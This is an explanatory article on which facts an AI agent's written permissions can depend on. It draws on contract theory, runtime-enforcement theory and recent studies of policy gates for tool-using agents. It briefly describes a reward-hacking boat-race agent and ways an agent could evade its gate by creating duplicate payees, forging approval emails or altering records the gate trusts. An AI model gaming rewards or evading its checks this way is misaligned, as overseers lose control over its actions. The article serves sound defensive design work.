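# Which facts an AI agent's permissions can depend on: observability, verifiability and written specifications

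## Observable facts, verifiable facts and permissions

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as sending messages, editing files or moving money. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. A specification is the written text a principal uses to limit what the agent may do. It can be a paragraph of instructions, a permission scheme or a set of formal rules. A clause is a single requirement in a specification, which the agent can keep or break separately from the others.

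Most permissions worth writing are conditional. For example, an agent may pay an invoice if the goods arrived, or forward a file if the manager agreed. The enforcer is whoever or whatever decides whether the condition held and acts on the answer, such as a program, a human reviewer or a court. If the enforcer has no way to find out whether the goods arrived, it can't apply the condition, however well the condition is written. Economists who study contracts worked on this problem long before language models were used as agents, and the vocabulary is mostly theirs.

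Take an office assistant that pays invoices and sends email for a firm, under six clauses:

- (a) Pay no more than 2,000 euros a day to any payee.
- (b) Send nothing after access is revoked.
- (c) Pay only for goods that were delivered.
- (d) Send no personal data to unapproved recipients.
- (e) Act only on requests the manager approved.
- (f) Choose the supplier that is best for the firm.

The enforcer here is a gate, a program that receives every action the agent proposes and allows, alters or blocks it before it takes effect. This gate can read the payment ledger, the current access list, the incoming invoices and the text of all mail, but it has no camera on the loading dock.

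### Observable, verifiable, contractible

A fact is observable if at least one party can perceive it, and verifiable if the enforcer can establish it from the available evidence. Dimitri (2018), in *A Characterization of Verifiability and Observability in Contracts*, points out that economists use "observable" in relation to the parties and "verifiable" in relation to the court. In Dimitri's example, two people agree that one will pay the other a euro if it rains tomorrow. It rains, and the loser refuses to pay. Both know it rained, but the court has to rely on the evidence it can collect, perhaps that the streets and nearly everyone in them were wet. It has to reach the correct verdict and give reasons for it.

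A fact is contractible if an enforceable clause can depend on it, which requires the fact to be verifiable and described clearly enough for the clause to be applied. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) counts a fact as non-contractible when nobody can observe it, when enforcers cannot verify it at reasonable cost, or when the parties cannot describe it unambiguously. Clause (f) has a problem with description, regardless of the evidence available, because it does not specify the period or level of risk for judging what is best for the firm.

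"Verifiable" also has a broad meaning and a strict one. Under Dimitri's formal definition, a fact is verifiable if there could be a court able to settle it, even one that would need a ruinously expensive monitoring device. He notes that economists usually use the strict meaning, which requires the device to be available. The strict meaning is the useful one for permissions, because a firm can't verify a delivery with a scanner it never bought.

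The agent, the people at the firm and the gate each have different information, and the differences change from clause to clause.

| Clause | What the agent has | What people at the firm can know | What the gate has |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Daily limit | Its own payments | The bank statement | Every payment and the running total |
| (b) Revoked access | Its last known status, perhaps stale | When somebody revoked access | The access list |
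| (c) Delivery | The invoice and the supplier's emails | Whether the crates are there | The invoice and the proposed payment |
| (d) Personal data | The text and the address | The same, if anyone reads the mail | The text and the address, with no label on the personal parts |
| (e) Approval | A message claiming approval | The manager's own memory | The same message |
| (f) Best supplier | Quotes and past prices | How the supplier turned out, months later | The name of the chosen supplier |

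Clauses (c) and (e) are the standard case in economics, where someone at the firm knows the relevant fact but the gate cannot verify it. For example, the gate cannot distinguish a forged email in the manager's name from a real one. Clause (b) is the reverse case. The agent may be the last to learn that it has lost access, but this does no harm as long as the gate has the current list. In clause (d), all the relevant text is visible, but it is hard to decide what counts as personal data.

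The line between observable and verifiable facts is less firm than the table suggests. *Incomplete Contracts and the Courts* describes the dominant assumption in the field as being that parties can observe some facts that courts cannot verify, and notes that critics dispute it. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, explains why the assumption is open to dispute. Suppose a research unit produces an invention, and both it and its customer can tell whether the invention is worth anything, but a court cannot. The contract could let the research unit describe a technique and let the customer either take it at a fixed price or refuse and pay nothing. The court then needs to know only whether the customer took it. So economists who call a fact "observable but nonverifiable" are also assuming, usually without saying so, that nobody has set up such an arrangement.

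Tirole's arrangement has two limits. If the two sides can renegotiate, the customer can refuse to pay, pretend the invention is worthless, and then bargain for it at half its value, so the contract cannot secure a fixed price above half. The arrangement also works only while the information still affects the parties' payoffs. It cannot help a court establish an employee's unmeasured past services, because those services have no effect on anyone's future payoff.

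Programmers also use "verify" to mean proving that a program meets its specification however it runs. A team could prove that the office assistant never pays unless the database field "delivered" reads true, and the proof would hold even if the warehouse clerk ticked that box every morning out of habit, whether or not anything had arrived. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) works out formally when an AI system may rely on a message and act on it. Alglave and Cousot say openly that their framework takes the domain facts, the meaning of messages, the grants of authority and the policy as inputs and does not check them. In their running example, a passport application, the agent checks a draft and records that it is ready. The applicant then edits a required field, but the "ready" record stays in the agent's context, although it describes only the earlier draft.

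Program proofs also have limits, but for a different reason. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) considers a program that never does anything visible. A rule about visible behaviour must class this program as either permitted or forbidden. No checkable rulebook can exactly describe whichever class contains it, because a program that has been silent so far may still act later. The proof uses the halting problem, the result that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This limit has no bearing on whether a crate arrived on Tuesday, which someone can check by looking and which even a perfect theorem prover could not help to establish.

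### The same-signal test

The idea of a verifiable fact has an exact form. Let a world *w* be a full description of everything a clause could depend on, and let *v*(*w*) be the verdict the clause gives there, allow or block. The enforcer does not get *w*. It gets a signal *s*(*w*), and its decision can depend on nothing else. The enforcer can then apply the rule exactly as written if and only if

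*s*(*w*) = *s*(*w*′) implies *v*(*w*) = *v*(*w*′), for every pair of possible worlds *w* and *w*′.

If two worlds produce the same signal but require different verdicts, the enforcer gives the same verdict in both and is wrong in one of them. If no such pair exists, each signal has a single correct verdict, which the enforcer can look up.

In the invoice example, the goods have or have not arrived and the invoice is genuine or forged, which gives four possible worlds. We assume the gate can detect only whether the invoice is genuine.

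| World | Goods | Invoice | Signal | Clause (c): pay only if delivered | Pay only genuine invoices | Pay only if delivered and genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delivered | Genuine | "genuine" | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| 2 | Not delivered | Genuine | "genuine" | Block | Allow | Block |
| 3 | Delivered | Forged | "forged" | Allow | Block | Block |
| 4 | Not delivered | Forged | "forged" | Block | Block | Block |

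Clause (c) fails the test twice. Worlds 1 and 2 look the same but need different verdicts, as do worlds 3 and 4. World 3 is plausible, since a fraudster who hears of a real delivery could send a bill with his own account number on it. Clause (c) as written allows that payment, which is probably not what the firm wanted. The rule about genuine invoices passes. The combined rule in the last column fails, but only on genuine invoices. When the signal is "forged", blocking is certain to be correct, because the combined rule requires it in both worlds that produce that signal.

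The number of rules a gate can apply depends on the signal it receives, even when the wording of the rules stays the same. Four worlds and two verdicts make sixteen possible rules. With a two-valued signal, the gate can apply exactly four of them: always allow, always block, allow only the genuine, and allow only the forged. A weaker gate that cannot detect a forgery receives the same signal in all four worlds, so it can apply only the first two. If a reliable delivery scan is added to the two-valued signal, each world has its own signal and the gate can apply all sixteen.

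This test appears in more than one field. Alglave and Cousot prove a version of it for AI agents: the most permissive sound guard accepts exactly the acceptable cases if and only if worlds that look alike never need different decisions. They also show that finding the smallest sufficient set of observation services can be hard. Given a finite table of worlds and a list of services, deciding whether some *k* of them are enough is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. This hardly matters for the office assistant, which has only a handful of facts, but it could for a firm with hundreds of data feeds.

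Control engineers had the same idea earlier, for machines whose controller misses some events. In *Supervisor Localization of Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation* (2015), the controller's action depends only on the set of states consistent with its observations. Engineers call the matching property "observability", which *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (2013) defines over pairs of "lookalike" event sequences. However, an engineer's observable rule is closer to what an economist would call a verifiable one.

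When a clause fails the test, the enforcer has to use a cruder rule, such as taking an action that is safe in every world it cannot rule out. When a clause passes, the result is reliable only if the list of worlds is complete. In Dimitri's example, a worker's effort is low or high, output is zero or one, and the contract groups these four cases by pay. If pay depends on output, low and high effort fall into the same group for a given output. If pay depends on effort, they fall into different groups, so by the same-signal test a court that sees only output could enforce the first scheme but not the second. Dimitri then adds a medium level of effort that the contract doesn't list. When it occurs, the court regards all four listed cases as possible and cannot settle on one. By his main theorem, a contract is verifiable only if the cases it lists are exactly the cases that can occur. Clause (c)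 has a similar gap, because it doesn't settle whether the goods were delivered when a supplier ships sixty chairs out of a hundred and bills for the hundred.

### Incomplete contracts and misspecified objectives

A complete contingent contract is an enforceable agreement that covers every action and every state of the world. An incomplete contract leaves some of them out. These are working definitions; Tirole complains that the literature doesn't clearly define an incomplete contract and that economists recognise one when they see it. He lists three usual explanations for the gaps. People cannot foresee everything, writing down what they do foresee costs too much, and courts have to understand and verify whatever the contract depends on. His examples of vague mandates include that of the US State Department, which is charged with "promoting the long-range security and well-being of the United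 States", and clause (f) is similarly vague about office work.

A contract can look complete and still have gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a contract to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars. It specifies a quantity, a date and a price, but not what happens if a hurricane wipes out the crop or the peas arrive rotten. They add that people sometimes leave gaps on purpose, because they expect to renegotiate once they know more or would rather have a third party fill the gap later.

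Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers of AI systems are in the same position as people who write contracts. In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a formula that scores what the system does, and the system learns to score well. The formula may not match what people want in situations the designer didn't consider. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finish the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match each cause of gaps in contracts to a cause of misspecified rewards. Drafting costs correspond to engineering costs, renegotiation to later revisions of the reward, and facts that a court cannot verify to rewards that nobody yet knows how to make a system learn. They conclude that misspecification is routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for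 it as contract theorists plan for gaps, partly by settling who decides whatever the contract leaves open.

Contracts between people work despite their gaps because much of their content comes from outside the text. Suppose a firm pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase appears in her path. She walks around it, even though her contract doesn't mention vases, because she would expect to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed if she broke it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that any robust solution must draw on norms outside the reward function, and that AI systems will need to predict which actions a community would condemn.

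They acknowledge some of the mismatches between contracts and AI systems in their own paper. Human agents have their own interests and need incentives, whereas an AI system in principle shares its designer's goal, at least until the stated reward diverges from the real aim. They also concede that penalties imposed from outside, such as damages or a lost reputation, "seem difficult to transpose to the AI context."

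A written permission is arguably more like a contract than a reward function is. The office assistant's clauses have a separate enforcer who must be convinced, which a reward function does not. For clause (c), the enforcer lacks evidence. This is the obstacle economists describe in contracts, and no advance in machine learning removes it by itself.

The comparison is weakest on timing. A court awards damages after a breach, and the prospect of damages deters people beforehand if they are paying attention and have something to lose. Software can prevent the breach itself. Alglave and Cousot's safeguard suppresses an event before it happens, so no more than 2,000 euros can leave the account under clause (a), whether or not the agent understands the rule or fears punishment. The safeguard can suppress only events the system controls, which excludes the actions of the clerk and the supplier.

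The gate also has less information than a court because it acts earlier. A court can call witnesses, order documents and wait a year, while the gate has only the signal available at the moment of payment. A fact can therefore be unverifiable for the gate but verifiable for an auditor six months later. Sometimes the fact does not exist yet. *AI Harness* (2026), a mathematical study of the software that vets an agent's proposed actions, makes the general point that if something goes wrong after the software has acted, and nothing in its data predicted it, even complete information about the earlier state would not have allowed a response fitted to that event. Suppose the firm also pays deposits, and adds a clause that allows them only for goods that will arrive. On the day of the payment, the gate has only a purchase order and an account number, so it cannot verify that the goods will arrive.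 If they don't, a court can later establish this from the empty warehouse and the unanswered letters to the supplier.

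## Sorting the clauses of an instruction and writing them as rules

The office assistant's six clauses came ready separated. Most instructions arrive as a page or more of prose in which one sentence can hold several requirements, and somebody has to take that page apart before a gate can apply any of it. The work has four steps:

1. Split the text until each clause has one condition and one consequence.
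2. Name the fact that the condition depends on.
3. Ask who can observe that fact, when they can observe it, and whether the agent can alter the record of it.
4. Assign the clause to a means of enforcement, such as the gate, a human reviewer or a later audit.

*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) gives an example of the first two steps from an assistant built into a car. One instruction is to close any window that is more than 20% open when the air conditioning goes on. A program turns this into a trigger (the command that starts the air conditioning), a reading (the position of each window), a threshold and a command to issue. With the four windows 25%, 100%, 0% and 10% open, the rule produces two commands, one for the driver's window and one for the passenger's. If the program cannot fit a rule to a real command with valid arguments, it leaves the rule as advice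 to the model and does not enforce it.

A form can help with naming the fact that a clause depends on. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes one with seven entries: who acts, the kind of action, the resource it affects, the precondition, the decision to take, the evidence that the decision leaves behind, and the person accountable for the rule. Every entry is easy to complete for Koch's example, a rule that only approved vendors may receive purchase orders. For clause (c) of the office assistant's instruction, the entries before evidence are also easy, but the evidence entry is difficult because the gate's log would show only that the gate had allowed the payment.

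People easily forget to ask whether the agent can alter the record a clause depends on. The gate applies clause (a) by adding up the day's payments to a payee. If the bank writes the ledger, the agent can change the total only by making payments. But if the agent can also create supplier records, it can enter the same supplier twice and send 2,000 euros to each entry, and both payments will be within the limit. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a gate that takes its facts only from tool results and the user's own messages. If the agent writes that the user has approved a transfer, the gate ignores the claim. But some tools return something the agent wrote earlier, such as a shared spreadsheet, and whoever sorts the clauses has to look for those tools one by one.

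For the office assistant, the four steps give this result:

| Clause | Fact it depends on | Who can observe it, and when | Can the agent alter the record? | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Daily limit | Total paid to this payee today | The gate, before each payment | Yes, if it can create payees | Gate with a running total |
| (b) Revoked access | Whether access is still in force | The gate, at the moment of sending | No, if only administrators edit the list | Gate |
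| (c) Delivery | Whether the goods arrived | Warehouse staff, on arrival | Yes, if it can fill in the "delivered" field | A person, until the gate gets a delivery scan |
| (d) Personal data | Whether the recipient is approved, and whether the text holds personal data | The gate has the list and the text before sending | Not the list, but it can reword the text | Gate for the recipient, judge for the text |
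| (e) Approval | Whether the manager approved this request | The manager, when approving | Yes, if it can write or forward the email | Gate, once approvals come from a system the agent can't write to |
| (f) Best supplier | How the suppliers compare, on criteria nobody has fixed | The firm, partly and months later | Yes, it chooses which quotes to report | The manager decides, with a later audit |

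Clause (d) contains two facts, one about the recipient and one about the text. The gate can look up the recipient in a list, but the text needs a judge, meaning a person or model that estimates whether a condition holds and can be wrong. Checking the recipient first makes sense because mail to approved recipients then needs no judge, and the judge's mistakes affect only the rest. Some policy languages can combine both kinds of check. In *Sapien* (2026), a rule can fix the order of an agent's actions, compare values between them, and pass a condition written in ordinary English to a language model.

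The clauses assigned to the gate differ in how much of the trace (the recorded sequence of an agent's actions and their results) the gate has to store. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) divides policies on this basis. An "action-local" policy needs only the current action. A "relational" policy needs data from earlier in the trace, as clause (e) does once the approval is recorded there. A "metric" policy limits how far back an earlier event counts, and clause (a) is similar, since yesterday's payments don't matter. "Content-semantic" policies depend on the meaning of free text, so monitors that check only the structure of a trace can't check them. Clause (c) fits none of these categories until a tool result records the delivery.

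### What instruction files contain

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) sorted real instructions in a similar way, as groundwork for a system that enforces them in the operating system. They collected 84 instruction files from 64 popular public code repositories, as they stood on 23 May 2026. Maintainers keep these files, with names like CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, to tell coding agents how to work on the project.

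The files contain 2,116 statements. Of these, 1,361 (64%) are policies, which require, forbid or set a condition on something the agent does. The rest describe the project. Zheng and colleagues checked each policy against four groups in order and put it in the first one that fit.

| What the policy concerns | Share of policies | Example from the files |
|---|---|---|
| Only reasoning, communication or style | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes." |
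| The contents of files | 38% | "Prefer const over let." |
| A single command, file access or connection | 29% | "Never push to main directly." |
| Several events, by their order or the flow of data between them | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing." |

They call everything outside the "reasoning or style" group "system-observable". That comes to 1,127 policies, or 83%.

Only 26.4% of the 1,127 system-observable policies include every detail needed to apply them. The rule against pushing to main does, but to apply the rule about the test suite, a program would also have to know which command runs the tests in that project. For 64.2% of the policies, the missing details are in the repository, and for the other 9.4% they depend on the current task, for instance on whether the user has granted an exception. About 298 of the 1,361 policies, or 22%, are therefore both system-observable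 and complete as written. Policies about several events are most often incomplete, with 95% leaving something out, and 81% of the repositories contain at least one such policy.

"System-observable" is a weaker label than "verifiable". Zheng and colleagues class the sample statement "Do not update dependencies without approval" as a single-event policy, because the update shows up as one command. But the approval may not show up anywhere, which is the same problem as in clause (e). The 83% is therefore better read as the share of policies where the regulated behaviour leaves some trace in the system, whether or not the system also holds the facts that make the behaviour right or wrong.

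Language model agents extracted the statements in two passes and labelled each one. A script then checked that the extracts matched the files word for word and covered them fully, and separate Claude and Codex agents cross-checked the result. Human annotators reviewed a stratified sample of 100 statements and confirmed the labels. Even if every label in a random sample of 100 were correct, the true error rate could still be about 3%, but that would hardly change the overall picture. The definitions are probably a larger source of uncertainty, because reviewers who share a definition can agree on a label that another reader would dispute.

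Coding projects may also be a poor guide to other work. Zheng and colleagues gave priority to recent AI-agent projects and excluded repositories without code. In such projects, nearly everything a rule mentions is a file, command or test that is already on the computer. An accounts department's rules also concern crates, signatures and what somebody said on the phone, so a smaller share of them is probably system-observable.

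### An airline's policy and a rubric for the gate

In *POLICYGUARD*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) extracted 43 requirements by hand from the 167-line airline policy in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. They asked whether a program could check each requirement from the arguments of the agent's call alone, meaning the values the agent fills in when it books, changes or cancels something. A program could check 14 of them this way, including the limit of five passengers per reservation. The other 29 (67%) are "process-level", which means that checking them requires the conversation with the customer, the result of an earlier lookup, or both. All five rules on cancelling a flight are process-level, as are six of the 13 booking rules. When Kang and colleagues reclassified three borderline requirements as checkable from the arguments, 26 of the 43 were still process-level.

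The two-thirds figure is not comparable with the 16% of coding policies that span several events, because Kang and colleagues count a lookup as part of the process. In their catalogue, ten of the 29 requirements need only a lookup. For example, customers can't change flights on a basic-economy ticket, and a gate with access to the reservation database could check the ticket type. Such a gate could handle 24 of the 43 requirements, made up of these ten and the 14 outside the 29. The remaining 19 need a person or program to read the conversation, for instance to find out whether the agent offered travel insurance. Some labels are debatable, such as the inclusion of the ban on compensation "for any other reason" among the 14, since the reason for a payment is usually in the conversation.

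Kang and colleagues also work out how much a gate loses by ignoring the history. Let *A* be the proposed call, *H* the history before it, and *p*(*H*, *A*) the probability that the call complies with the policy, given both. A gate that sees only *A* has to give the same score to every history that ends in the same call. If squared error measures its mistakes, the least it can add to the error of a gate that sees everything is

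E[Var(*p*(*H*, *A*) | *A*)],

the average variance of *p* among histories that end in the same call. Suppose the call that books a flight looks the same whether or not the customer confirmed it, and half of all such calls follow a confirmation. The best score available is then 0.5, and the added error is 0.25. If nine calls in ten follow a confirmation, the added error falls to 0.09. This extends the same-signal test, which shows only whether the gate must err somewhere. In an experiment, Kang and colleagues removed the conversation from the input of a model that checked calls, and left everything else as it was. On tasks where the agent should have acted, the success rate fell from 26% to zero over 104 simulated runs.

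Unlike either count, Koch's rubric covers whether anyone needs to stop the action beforehand. Koch treats a clause as a strong candidate for a gate only when the event is observable in advance, the rule is definite enough, the interruption is tolerable and a later review would come too late. The other criteria for a gate are that the clause takes little ethical or social judgment, mistakes are hard to undo and the outcome leaves clear evidence. Clause (c) fails only on observability. Money sent to a fraudulent supplier is hard to recover, so the firm has good reason to buy a delivery scanner rather than leave the clause to its auditors.

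Koch applies the rubric to an imaginary procurement agent. A rule that purchases above 5,000 euros require human approval scores high because the gate receives an approval token with an identity and a time on it. The office assistant's gate cannot check clause (e), which looks much the same, because that gate receives an email instead of a token. A requirement that supplier rankings be fair, explainable and open to challenge scores low, so Koch assigns it to periodic audits and human review. For the rule that the agent may use only the systems it needs, much of the enforcement happens before the agent runs, because the firm never gives it credentials for other systems. Koch proposes the method with one worked example and leaves testing it on real agents to future work.

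### Translating clauses into code

The next step is to write the gate's clauses as code, and several teams have used a language model for this. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026), one model writes the rules and two critics check them. The rules are in Cedar, an open-source language for access permissions from Amazon Web Services. The "hard" critic, an ordinary program, rejects rules that have faulty syntax, refer to things the system doesn't have, contradict each other, or can never apply. The "soft" critic uses language models to compare the rules with the original text. The first model then receives the critics' objections and tries again.

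Mondl and colleagues, all at the company Sondera, tried this on an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. Hong and colleagues had written the policy and coded 23 of its rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs through their Cedar rules, including 300 ordinary runs in which the hand-coded rules were in force and none of them was violated. The Cedar rules blocked 167 of these. Mondl and colleagues take this as evidence that their translation covers more of the policy, and it probably does. They also say that their block rate is consistently higher than the violation rate Hong and colleagues found, but in their results it is lower in both conditions where the agent sent raw web requests.

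A block rate can't show whether the blocks were correct. On ordinary tasks, across all three set-ups, 259 runs included an attempt to change a record, and the Cedar rules blocked 253 of them. The agents may have broken some rule nearly every time, or the rules may be too strict. The rule that writes need confirmation and the rule that the agent must first restate who the patient is fired 416 times each, as expected if both denied every write. Cedar also keeps no record of earlier actions, so another component has to supply the history for any rule about what must happen before a write.

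Yu and colleagues at the company Corners looked at what goes wrong when a model's rules are enforced without being checked first. In their system, a language model proposes rules in five separate attempts, and ordinary code then repairs, rejects or merges them. For an airline policy, 79 candidates became 10 rules, and for a retail policy, 53 became 5. Merging duplicates accounts for most of the reduction, but 37% of the airline candidates and 13% of the retail ones had structural faults. The retail policy, for example, requires the agent to authenticate the customer first. The model's rule blocked every tool until that was done, including the two tools that do the authenticating, so the agent could never have used any of them. For the airline policy, the model required the customer's consent before the agent could even look up a flight's status.

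Code can find faults like these by comparing the names in a rule with the list of available tools. That comparison can't detect a rule that runs without errors but means the opposite of the text. In a trial on a telephone company's policy, the policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiled rule instead blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying the rule over recorded conversations from an agent without a gate. In the agent's successful runs, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition, attached to the tool that restores a suspended line, would have refused none of 44 calls, so they kept it there.

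The form of a rule also determines what happens when a fact is missing. If there is no delivery record, the gate blocks the payment under "pay only if the record shows delivery" but allows it under "do not pay if the record shows no delivery." Yu and colleagues' compiler therefore prefers the first form for approvals and confirmations. In *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a rule can return "unknown" as well as true or false, so the designer can decide separately what the agent should do when evidence is missing.

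Yu and colleagues report that the gate cut the share of record-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. But these figures cover only the clauses they encoded in a separate hand-written reference, 16 for the airline and 11 for the retailer. Kang and colleagues found 43 requirements in the same airline policy, although the two teams may have divided sentences differently. The retail reference first had nine rules, and an audit showed that it missed some violations of two clauses. Yu and colleagues added two rules to catch them, and the violation rate with the gate rose from 3.3% to 6.9%. The agent, the gate and the recorded runs had not changed. The rate rose because the reference now counted violations of two clauses for which the gate had no rule.

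The airline figure depends heavily on how one reads the clause requiring the customer's explicit confirmation before a change. Of the calls made without the gate, 66.3% were violations if each change needs its own "yes", but only 36.8% were if one "yes" can cover a batch of changes announced together. Yu and colleagues also had a language model check a sample of 160 calls, and it disagreed with their reference on 77. They attributed 43 of these disagreements to different readings of the confirmation clause. The policy's owner should choose a reading before anyone translates the policy, since otherwise the programmer or model translating it will settle the reading without the owner's knowledge.

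Bhat and colleagues have a model write each rule in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, then write the checking code and prove that the two agree. A person has to read only the formal rule, not the code. But if the formal rule misstates the policy, the code will contain the same mistake. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats whether a policy captures what its users intended as an open research problem.

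### Unsound and vacuous rules

Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, measured how often people and models misread restrictions in access policies. They studied prohibitions that a gate enforces whatever any other part of the system recommends. They call such a prohibition sound if it blocks no request that the full policy grants, and unsound if it blocks at least one. Alglave and Cousot call a guard sound if it accepts only acceptable cases, so an unsound guard in their sense lets too much through rather than blocking too much.

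One of the policies includes the rule "Only members of the sales department can send, view, or search invoices." The obvious translation, which denies these actions to everyone outside sales, conflicts with another rule in the same policy that lets auditors read invoices. The table simplifies this to three possible requests, and a dash means the prohibition doesn't apply.

| Request | Full policy | Deny invoices to anyone outside sales | Deny invoices to anyone outside sales, except auditors | Deny "bills" to anyone outside sales |
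|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sales clerk views an invoice | Allow | – | – | – |
| An auditor views an invoice | Allow | Deny | – | – |
| A driver views an invoice | Deny | Deny | Deny | – |
| Result | | Unsound | Sound | Vacuous |

The last translation is vacuous, meaning it covers no possible request. The system files these documents under "invoice", so a rule about "bills" never applies, even though it looks like a restriction. The rule still passes the test for soundness, because a rule that blocks nothing can't block anything the policy grants. A translation therefore needs to be tested for both soundness and vacuity.

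Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati checked every possible request in five public policies, including 794,250 in the largest. One of the two researchers translated 23 explicit restrictions, and 16 of the translations were unsound. Three language models, which saw the prose but not the formal rules, together produced 109 such translations, of which 63 were unsound. Half of the largest model's translations were unsound. A firm that used the researcher's or any one model's translations unchecked would have denied between 16% and 78% of the requests that the policies grant. Vacuous rules were less common, at 12 of the models' 113.

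Most of the errors occur because a policy's author writes "only" with one part of the document in mind, while the permissions in force are the sum of every rule in it. Other rules allowed 97% of the wrongly blocked requests. One policy says in one section that only the Provisioning group can receive stock refill notifications, and in another that only Technician Support can. Each sentence is about a different company that shares the system, so they conflict only when read outside their sections.

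All the explicit restrictions came from two of the five policies, each written for several companies. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati warn against treating their rates as a general estimate. A short policy for one office would probably do better, but the mechanism could still appear wherever a document has an "only" and an exception several pages later.

### Checking for omissions and inventions

An exhaustive check of this kind requires a formal version of the full policy. A firm that has only prose must compare the two texts by hand, in both directions. Kang and colleagues did this for a checklist that a language model had generated from the airline policy. They first looked in the checklist for each of the policy's 43 requirements, and found 34 stated exactly, 8 partly covered and 1 missing. The missing requirement was that a customer can't change cabin after flying any part of the trip. They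 then looked in the policy for support for each of the checklist's 48 items. Two items had none, including a check on who owned the reservation, and three more were stricter than the policy. The checklist also gave some passengers three free bags where the policy allows four.

Comparing in only one direction would have missed some of these errors, because starting from the policy misses requirements that exist only in the checklist, and starting from the checklist misses requirements it omits. The errors remained even after a second language model had reviewed the checklist against the policy. Kang and colleagues did the comparison themselves and settled their differences by discussion, so their counts reflect a consensus and don't measure how well independent readers would agree.

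After the comparison, each rule needs test cases on both sides of its boundary. Suppose a model translates clause (a) as "block any payment over 2,000 euros". The limit and the action match the text, but the translation drops the daily total, so two payments of 1,500 euros to the same payee on the same day would both go through. A second pair of payments, one late in the evening and one the next morning, should go through. If the gate blocks the later one, the translation has probably replaced the calendar day with a rolling 24-hour period, which isn't in the instruction.

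The firm can also replay a new rule over last month's records, as Yu and colleagues did, and look at every payment it would have stopped. Well-chosen cases are a better test than random samples. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati calculate that if a rule wrongly blocks 400 of 600,000 requests, a random sample of 1,000 has about an even chance of missing all 400. Nearly all of their errors came from rules elsewhere in the document, so a better method is to take each "only" in the text and search the other pages for anyone else with the same permission.

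## Rules that can be enforced before an action takes effect

Even if the firm has translated its clauses correctly and the gate can read every fact they mention, the gate has to decide on each action when the agent proposes it, before observing what the agent or anyone else does next. This alone prevents it from enforcing some ordinary rules, such as "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation".

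### Safety properties and liveness properties

A trace can include events other than the agent's own actions, such as an administrator revoking access. It may be endless, because nobody fixes in advance which action will be the last. A prefix is the part of a trace up to some moment. In the theory of enforcement, a rule is the set of traces it permits.

A bad prefix is one that no continuation can repair. Once the assistant has paid a supplier called Alder 2,100 euros on Monday, it has broken clause (a), whatever it does on Tuesday. A rule is a safety property if every trace that breaks it has a bad prefix. If *P* is the set of permitted traces, this means:

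for every trace *x* outside *P*, there is a number *n* such that the first *n* events of *x*, followed by any continuation *y*, give a trace outside *P*.

The word "safety" implies nothing about danger here. A rule that every email must begin with "Dear" is a safety property too.

A liveness property has no bad prefixes, because every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies the rule. The confirmation rule is an example, because if the assistant has made forty payments and confirmed none of them, it can still comply by confirming them all tomorrow. Some clauses combine a safety property with a liveness property, such as "confirm every payment, and pay nobody more than 2,000 euros a day". The first step of the sorting procedure separates the two.

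### Stopping actions, holding them back and only observing them

In 2000, Schneider studied a monitor that sees each action of a program and can either let it pass or end the run. He showed that the rules such a monitor can enforce are the safety properties, as Khoury and Hallé recount in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2018). They also give the two tests that most later work uses to define enforcement. The monitor must be sound, meaning that everything it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it leaves a run unchanged if the run already obeys the rule. Without the transparency test, a monitor that blocked everything would count as enforcing clause (a).

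"Sound" here has roughly the sense that Alglave and Cousot give it. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati's sense is closer to transparency.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) described a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, which can hold an action back and release it later, or insert an action of its own. It can enforce the confirmation rule by keeping each payment in a queue until the confirmation appears, then releasing both. Khoury and Hallé call the rules that an edit automaton can enforce this way renewal properties. An endless trace satisfies such a rule exactly when it keeps returning to points where the rule is satisfied so far. Renewal properties include all safety properties and some liveness properties.

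The queue helps the firm only if the confirmation can arrive while the payment waits. If the confirmation is the manager's signature, it can, but then the firm could have written "make no payment before the manager signs", which is a safety property that an ordinary gate can enforce. If the confirmation is the supplier's receipt, the queue doesn't help, because the supplier can't issue a receipt until the money arrives. Ligatti and his co-authors pointed out the same difficulty with email, where a monitor can't pretend to send a message and wait for the reply before deciding whether to send it.

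In *What Can Be Enforced?*, a preprint on agents that use tools, Ray (2026) gives a proof based on this difficulty. Suppose that payments are irreversible and a rule requires the assistant to confirm each payment after making it. A transparent gate must not interfere with a run that obeys the rule. When the assistant proposes a payment, the gate has to allow it, because it can't yet tell whether the assistant will confirm. If the assistant never does, the rule is broken and the gate can't recall the money.

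The firm can replace the rule with a stricter one, such as "make no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed". This is a safety property, and a gate that can read the receipts can enforce it. The stricter rule leaves at most one payment unconfirmed at any time, but it doesn't guarantee that the last confirmation will arrive.

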